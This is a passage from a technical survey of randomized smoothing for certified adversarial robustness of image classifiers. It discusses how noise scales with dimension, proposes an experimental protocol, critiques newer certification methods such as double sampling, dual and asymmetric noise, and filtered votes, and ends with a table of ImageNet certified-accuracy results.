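| Typical largest noise coordinate | 0.92 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Accuracy on clean images | 77% | 77% | 77% |

In the last column, the noise in a typical pixel is larger than the difference between black and white, but the classifier is as accurate as before. It would also be correct and certified at an ℓ2 radius of 3.5 on 42% of images, the same share as the original at a radius of 0.5. On real ImageNet photographs, which have the same dimension, Cohen and colleagues reached only 12% at a radius of 3.0. Dimension alone therefore doesn't determine how much noise a classifier can tolerate.

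The lower bounds still hold in this example, because the noise per pixel grows like √d, as they require. The example contradicts only the further claim that more noise lowers accuracy, which depends on what the additional pixels contain. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, describe Cohen and colleagues' argument that smoothing scales to larger images and the later proofs that ℓp certificates shrink with dimension. The two are compatible because the proofs hold σ and the vote shares fixed, while the argument about resolution allows σ to increase.

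The example also shows that the factor of √(log d) can have no effect on a classifier's accuracy. From the first column to the last, σ grows by a factor of 7 and the largest noise coordinate by a factor of 8.7. The extra 24% comes from the logarithmic growth of the Gaussian maximum, and it doesn't change accuracy here.

In real photographs, extra pixels are partly redundant and partly new information. If the noise that a network tolerates at a given accuracy grows like d^β, the certified ℓ∞ radius changes like d^(β − 1/2). Exact copies of pixels give β = 1/2, and the enlarged images in Blum and colleagues' experiment behaved much the same way. If the extra pixels didn't help at all, β would be 0 and the radius would shrink like 1/√d. The result of an experiment that increases d therefore depends on the images, the network and the source of the new pixels, as well as on the noise.

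### A protocol

A good test separates the growth of the noise with dimension, which we can calculate, from its effect on accuracy, which we have to measure on trained networks. For example, if we compare Gaussian and cos² noise at the same small total variation distance, the ratio of their largest coordinates should grow like √(log d).

1. **State the formula, its constant and its rivals before measuring anything.** Here the claim could be that the Gaussian's median largest coordinate is between 0.42 and 0.45 times √(ln d) times that of cos² noise, for every d above 3,000. One rival is a constant ratio and another is a small power of d. It is also worth calculating where the rivals diverge, because some claims are untestable in practice, like the advantage of Steinke and Ullman's correction method beyond d = 10⁷⁰.

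2. **Test the noise without a classifier, over as many dimensions as possible.** The calculated ratio is 1.24 at the size of CIFAR-10, 1.48 at the size of ImageNet, 1.96 at d = 10⁹ and 2.29 at d = 10¹². The claim survives. A constant ratio fails immediately, and a power of d fitted to the two image sizes predicts 3.04 at d = 10¹², which is a third too high.

3. **Change only the dimension when adding a classifier.** The same images should appear at every size, with the same classes, number of network parameters and training procedure. One set of images should consist of exact copies in blocks, with σ proportional to √d. An ideal classifier would have the same accuracy at every size, so any decline measures a failure of training or architecture. A second set, made by shrinking detailed photographs to several sizes, would then show how much real detail changes the result.

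4. **Use one measure of noise throughout.** Standard deviation per pixel is the natural choice for accuracy, given the results of Kumar and colleagues, and E‖z‖∞ is the right choice for testing the bounds of Zheng and colleagues. Changing from one to the other as d grows introduces a factor of √(log d) that has nothing to do with the classifier.

5. **Report the uncertainty and every rival that remains.** If the errors at the two image sizes are 1% each, the fitted exponent for the Gaussian maximum is 0.056 ± 0.004. This excludes a constant but not √(ln d). The report should give both facts, and should predict the largest dimension from the smaller ones before including it in the fit.

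The second step is exact for many distributions. For example, Blum and colleagues give a formula for uniform noise in a cube. At a total variation distance of 0.4, this noise needs 33 times the Gaussian's standard deviation on CIFAR-10 and 230 times on ImageNet. Two dimensions are enough to distinguish that sevenfold increase from logarithmic growth, if we have a reason to exclude more complicated formulas.

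The correction algorithm that attains the ℓ∞ bound has to be tested by simulation instead of exact calculation. At CIFAR-10's dimension, the largest coordinate of Gaussian noise varies by about 8% from draw to draw, so the average over 1,000 draws has a standard error of about 0.25%. If the algorithm's output varies by a similar amount, measuring its size to within 1% would take little compute.

The third step takes much more computation. If the certified radius contained an unexpected factor of 1/√(ln d), enlarging images from 32 to 64 pixels a side would reduce the radius by 8%. The results of Cohen and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25 suggest that this would lower certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 by about three percentage points. Separate samples of 500 images are too small to detect such a change reliably.

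Using all 10,000 test images reduces the standard error of each accuracy to 0.5 points. Certifying them takes about 42 hours per network on one graphics processor, at the 15 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues report. The experimenter would also need to train several networks at each size, since differences between training runs could easily produce a three-point change. Even a clear result would show only that accuracy fell by that amount between two sizes, and a small power of d would explain the decline equally well.

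## Mechanisms and certificates outside the assumptions of the bounds

The lower bounds apply only to methods that use the same noise distribution for every image and compute the certificate only from vote shares under that noise. The certificate must also hold for each image and for every base classifier with those shares. Newer methods drop at least one of these assumptions and report larger radii or higher accuracy. None of them contradicts a bound, and in some cases the better result is for a weaker guarantee.

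The bounds on E‖z‖∞ assume additive noise, which can take a pixel to any value. Clipping every pixel to the range from 0 to 1 after adding Gaussian noise is enough to break this assumption. The mechanism stays D_MR-robust because clipping is post-processing, but no pixel can now change by more than 1. On ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and ε = 0.53, additive noise must have an expected largest coordinate of at least 2.7. The clipped mechanism can stay below that because the change to a pixel now depends on the pixel's value. This doesn't help the classifier, though, since a network could always clip its own input.

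### More information about the base classifier

Two networks can have the same vote share but very different decision boundaries, so an ordinary certificate must hold for the worse one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, 2022) rule out some of the possible networks by measuring a second vote share under another noise distribution. The smoothed classifier still uses only the first distribution. The certified radius is the largest distance within which the smoothed prediction stays the same for every base classifier with both vote shares.

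Their main theorem needs a concentration assumption. The network must classify correctly throughout a ball centered on the image that contains a fixed fraction of its Gaussian-noised copies, except perhaps on a set of probability zero. Under this assumption, the certified ℓ2 radius is at least 0.02σ√d for large enough d, whereas the ordinary radius doesn't grow with d.

The theorem also requires smoothing noise whose length varies widely. Li and colleagues use a density proportional to ‖z‖₂^(−2k)·exp(−‖z‖₂²/(2s²)), with k just below d/2 and s chosen to keep the expected squared length at dσ². They call this generalized Gaussian noise, but Ganesh and Zhao use that name for a different family. With k = 1,530 on CIFAR-10, the length varies by about 20% from draw to draw, compared with 1.3% for ordinary Gaussian noise.

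In high dimensions, a noise vector is nearly perpendicular to any given shift, so a shift of 0.02σ√d lengthens a vector of length σ√d by only 0.02%. Almost as many noisy copies fall inside the ball as before, and the network labels all of those correctly. More than half of this noise lies inside the ball, so the correct label keeps its majority.

Double sampling avoids a premise of the bounds and doesn't attain any of them. It covers only classifiers that make no errors inside the ball. By Blum and colleagues' theorem, a shift of order σ√d makes the total variation distance approach 1 as d grows, so no certificate that holds for every base classifier could cover such a shift.

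But sampling can't confirm that there are no errors. On ImageNet, 0.02σ√d is 7.8σ. If the network is wrong in a thin cap of the ball, starting 7.8σ from the centre, noise around the original image almost never lands there, but after a shift of 7.8σ about half the noise lies beyond the plane where the cap begins. Unless the vote under the main noise is almost unanimous too, ruling out such a cap takes more than 10¹⁵ noisy copies. Li and colleagues report radii that rise with dimension when they use 200,000 to 800,000 copies, but at those sample sizes the radii could not keep growing like √d for long.

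Li and colleagues write that a well-trained ImageNet classifier "may satisfy" the assumption for "a significant portion of inputs". Ordinary certificates allow a rough estimate of that portion. The lengths of ImageNet noise vectors differ by only about 0.2%, so a network that never errs on the shorter half probably errs very rarely on the rest, and so has a very high vote share. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 1.5 requires a vote share of at least 99.87%, and in the tests of Xia and colleagues between 24% and 35% of ImageNet images reached that radius, depending on the training method. At this noise level, then, perhaps a third of images at most come close to meeting the assumption.

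Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, repeated the experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. They confirmed that double sampling generally improves on the ordinary certificate for the same generalized noise. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and standard noise training, it raised the average certified radius from 0.435 to 0.467. But ordinary Gaussian noise with the ordinary certificate reached 0.503, and it also did better with the two other training methods they tried. Adding double sampling to Gaussian noise slightly reduced the radius. The second vote share therefore recovered only part of the radius lost by switching from Gaussian to generalized noise.

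In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) ask what certificates could achieve with many noise distributions. They attribute the known limits to using a single distribution both to smooth and to gather information. For example, no attack can succeed against a base classifier that always outputs A. Yet with uniform noise in a Euclidean ball of fixed radius, the vote share that a single-noise certificate can guarantee after a fixed shift tends to zero as the dimension d grows. Almost all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface, so the shifted ball hardly overlaps the original.

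Enough different noise distributions can provably bring the certificate as close as desired to the true worst case. The proof covers the space with small cubes and measures the vote in each. Even two cubes along each coordinate would make about 10⁹²⁵ cubes on CIFAR-10. Far fewer distributions are enough if we know the shape of the boundary in advance. For a cone whose tip and axis we know, two are enough.

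Ettedgui and colleagues also looked for loose certificates in three CIFAR-10 networks smoothed with uniform noise. If a single-noise certificate is tight, the correct label's vote share must fall as the ball of noise grows. When they increased the ball's radius by 0.05, the share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images. This is weak evidence of looseness, because sampling error alone could produce a rise about half the time when the true vote share hardly changes. Ettedgui and colleagues did not implement a working certificate with several noises. Other researchers have used the gradient of the vote share as extra information, but Li and colleagues describe the improvement as relatively marginal and the number of samples needed as large.

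### Smoothing in fewer dimensions

The dual smoothing of Xia and colleagues, which splits an image in two and averages the votes from the halves, has its own formula for the radius. If label A gets at least p₁ of the votes from one half and p₂ from the other, the certified radius is

R = (σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

An adversary has to divide the perturbation between the halves. To overturn the average vote, the lengths of the two parts must add up to at least σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)). For a given sum, the whole perturbation is shortest when the parts are equally long, so the radius is this minimum sum divided by √2. With vote shares of 0.9 in both halves, the radius is 1.81σ, compared with 1.28σ for ordinary smoothing.

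Cohen and colleagues proved that 1.28σ is the best possible radius for every base classifier, but their worst-case classifier combines pixels from the whole image. Dual smoothing avoids this case because no network receives the whole image. The lower bounds still apply to the noise in each half of the image. Splitting the image into more parts would increase the radius roughly with the square root of the number of parts, provided that each part still shows enough of the object.

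On 500 ImageNet images, dual smoothing raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 48.4% to 52.0% with ordinary noise training, and from 46.2% to 53.4% with a network that removes noise first. At radius 2.0, certified accuracy rose from zero to 21.0% with ordinary noise training. The baseline was zero because Xia and colleagues used σ of at most 0.5 for ordinary smoothing, and the largest radius that can be certified at that level with 100,000 noisy copies is 1.9. With σ = 1.0, Cohen and colleagues reached 19% at radius 2.0 using ordinary smoothing.

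Another approach projects the image onto a k-dimensional subspace and smooths it there. Changes perpendicular to the subspace then have no effect, so the certified region extends without limit in d − k directions. Xia and colleagues say that one such method, by Pfrommer and colleagues (2023), improves the lower bound on the region's volume. But volume is a poor guide to the worst case. On ImageNet, stretching a region by 1% in every direction multiplies its volume by 10⁶⁵⁰. An adversary can still choose a direction inside the subspace, where the ℓ2 radius follows the usual formula and the noise bounds apply with k in place of d.

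### Noise that varies between images or pixels

Using a single σ for all images is a compromise between accuracy and radius. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses one smoothed network to choose σ for each image and another to classify the image with that σ. (Despite the title, the method is unrelated to splitting images.) If the choice of σ can't change within a distance R₁, and the label at that σ can't change within R₂, then the final label can't change within the smaller of the two distances. The total error probability is at most the sum of the error probabilities for the two steps.

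This method drops the assumption that all images receive the same noise. But within each certified ball it is ordinary Gaussian smoothing, so the lower bounds apply there unchanged, and any gain comes from matching the noise to the image.

Sun and colleagues report relative improvements of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% over an earlier variable-noise method on ImageNet at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. However, a fixed σ of 0.5 did better than their method at all three radii, with 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8% compared with 60.6%, 48.0% and 33.6%. At radius 2.0, a fixed σ of 1.0 reached 24.0%, compared with 17.0% for their method. Variable noise has the advantage of covering the whole range of radii with one system, but it takes about 60% more computing time.

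Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) vary the noise between pixels in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*. If the noise on pixel i has standard deviation σᵢ, rescaling each pixel turns the problem into ordinary smoothing, and the certified region becomes an ellipsoid. The certified ℓ2 radius depends on the smallest σᵢ, because an adversary can put the whole perturbation on the pixel with the least noise. Noise patterns shared by all images improved the certified radius only slightly, and one type lowered it on CIFAR-10.

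Their best results come from a network that uses the image to compute both the noise levels and an offset that it adds to the pixels. On ImageNet, they report certified accuracy of 62% at radius 0.5, 50% at 2.0 and 43% at 3.0. On CIFAR-10, they report 65% at radius 2.25, compared with 23% for the best earlier result they list.

These figures are for a different guarantee, because the proof uses the clean image to compute the noise levels and the offset, then keeps both fixed while the adversary changes the image. Hong and colleagues defend this by arguing that a certificate concerns a particular clean input. But a deployed classifier receives only the altered image, so the noise it computes would be different.

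Suppose, as an extreme case, that the first network recognizes a cat in the clean image and adds 1,000 to one pixel as a signal. A base classifier that uses only that pixel will output "cat" whatever the adversary does, and we can make the calculated radius as large as we like by raising σ. Nothing suggests that the trained networks do anything this crude, but the proof doesn't exclude it. Hong and colleagues also observe that their network produces large offsets.

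### Certificates computed from filtered votes

Counting votes only from noisy copies on which the network is confident can produce a false certificate. Khilji and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with noise of σ = 1. The base classifier labels negative values "left" and positive values "right", and the filter keeps only noisy copies below −1 or above 1.

At the input −0.1, "left" gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, which gives a radius of 0.19. That radius is false because the label changes at zero, only 0.1 away. The error arises because moving the input also changes how many copies the filter keeps. With cutoffs at ±5, the same majority occurs only about 0.03 from the boundary. Filtered vote shares alone therefore can't guarantee any positive radius.

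Counting the discarded copies in the total fixes this. In the example, 18.4% of all copies are kept and labelled "left" and 13.6% are kept and labelled "right". With these shares, the formula gives exactly 0.1. On a publicly released CIFAR-10 classifier with such a filter, shares of only the kept copies gave an apparent certified accuracy of 60.1% at radius 0.5, while the valid calculation gave 32.0%. The same network reached 39.2% without the filter, so the filter lowered certified accuracy.

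Khilji and colleagues also prove that filters that keep a convex set are safe. For example, we could draw each noisy pixel from a Gaussian centred on the true value but restricted to the range from 0 to 1. This mechanism is D_MR-robust with the same ε as ordinary Gaussian noise, even though its output is bounded. Unlike the range of bounded additive noise, this range doesn't move with the image. The lower bounds assume additive noise, so they don't apply to this mechanism, but that doesn't show that it makes classifiers more accurate.

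For some non-convex filters, a limit on the spread of the remaining copies allows a certificate based on Rényi divergence. Khilji and colleagues tested such a certificate on 2,000 images similar to those in CIFAR-10. At radius 0.5, it covered 381 images, while a certificate based on counting the discarded copies covered none. Smoothing without a filter covered 529.

### Guarantees that hold on average

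Zargarbashi and colleagues keep the noise but change the guarantee. They run the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images and use the results to set a confidence threshold. A new image passes if the network's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds the threshold. This guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future images both pass and have a label that the perturbation has changed.

On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the full certificate reached 56.1% certified accuracy with 2,000 runs of the network per image. The shorter test reached 48.5% with 51 runs, 50 of which choose the label. At radius 0.5, the full certificate reached 47.6% and the shorter test reached 28.0%. Apart from the permitted errors, the shorter test can't achieve more than the full certificate, so it can't avoid a lower bound on noise.

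The 5% is a share of all images, not just those that pass. At radius 0.5, only 29% passed, so the guarantee alone would allow about one in six of those to be wrong. The measured error was much lower, at 0.26% of all images. The guarantee also assumes that the clean images come from the same population as the calibration images, so it doesn't protect against an adversary who picks the kinds of image on which the test is least reliable.

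Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead change the set of perturbations to cover simultaneous changes to an image and its accompanying text, in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*.

### How far certified accuracy has moved

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at three ℓ2 radii, using the best reported noise setting for each radius. The second row gives Sun and colleagues' results for a method by Carlini and colleagues. The method removes the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and then classifies the denoised image with a large transformer.

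| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | Each image |
| Diffusion model and transformer, fixed σ | 64% | 52% | 24% | Each image |
| Dual smoothing, Xia and colleagues | 58% | 44% | 29% | Each image |
| Variable σ, Sun and colleagues | 61% | 48% | 17% | Each image |
| Asymmetric noise, Hong and colleagues | 62% | 58% | 50% | Each image, with noise computed from the clean version |
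| One noisy copy, Zargarbashi and colleagues | 34% | – | – | Images on average |

Most of the progress between the first two rows comes from better networks, since both use ordinary Gaussian noise and the same formula. To certify a radius of 1.0 with σ = 0.5, a network must give the right label on at least 97.7% of noisy copies of an image. The share of ImageNet images that meet this standard has risen from 37% to 52%. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 has risen from 43% in 2019 to 68% with a diffusion model and dual smoothing. Smoothing also remains ahead of certificates that don't use noise. The best of these that Zargarbashi and colleagues list reaches 41% on ImageNet, at a radius of only 0.14.

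For ℓ∞ perturbations, the conversion factor of √d still applies, so certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 on ImageNet requires an ℓ2 radius of 3.04. Certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 3.0 was 12% in 2019. It has since risen to 23% for the best method that uses ordinary Gaussian noise in the comparison by Hong and colleagues.
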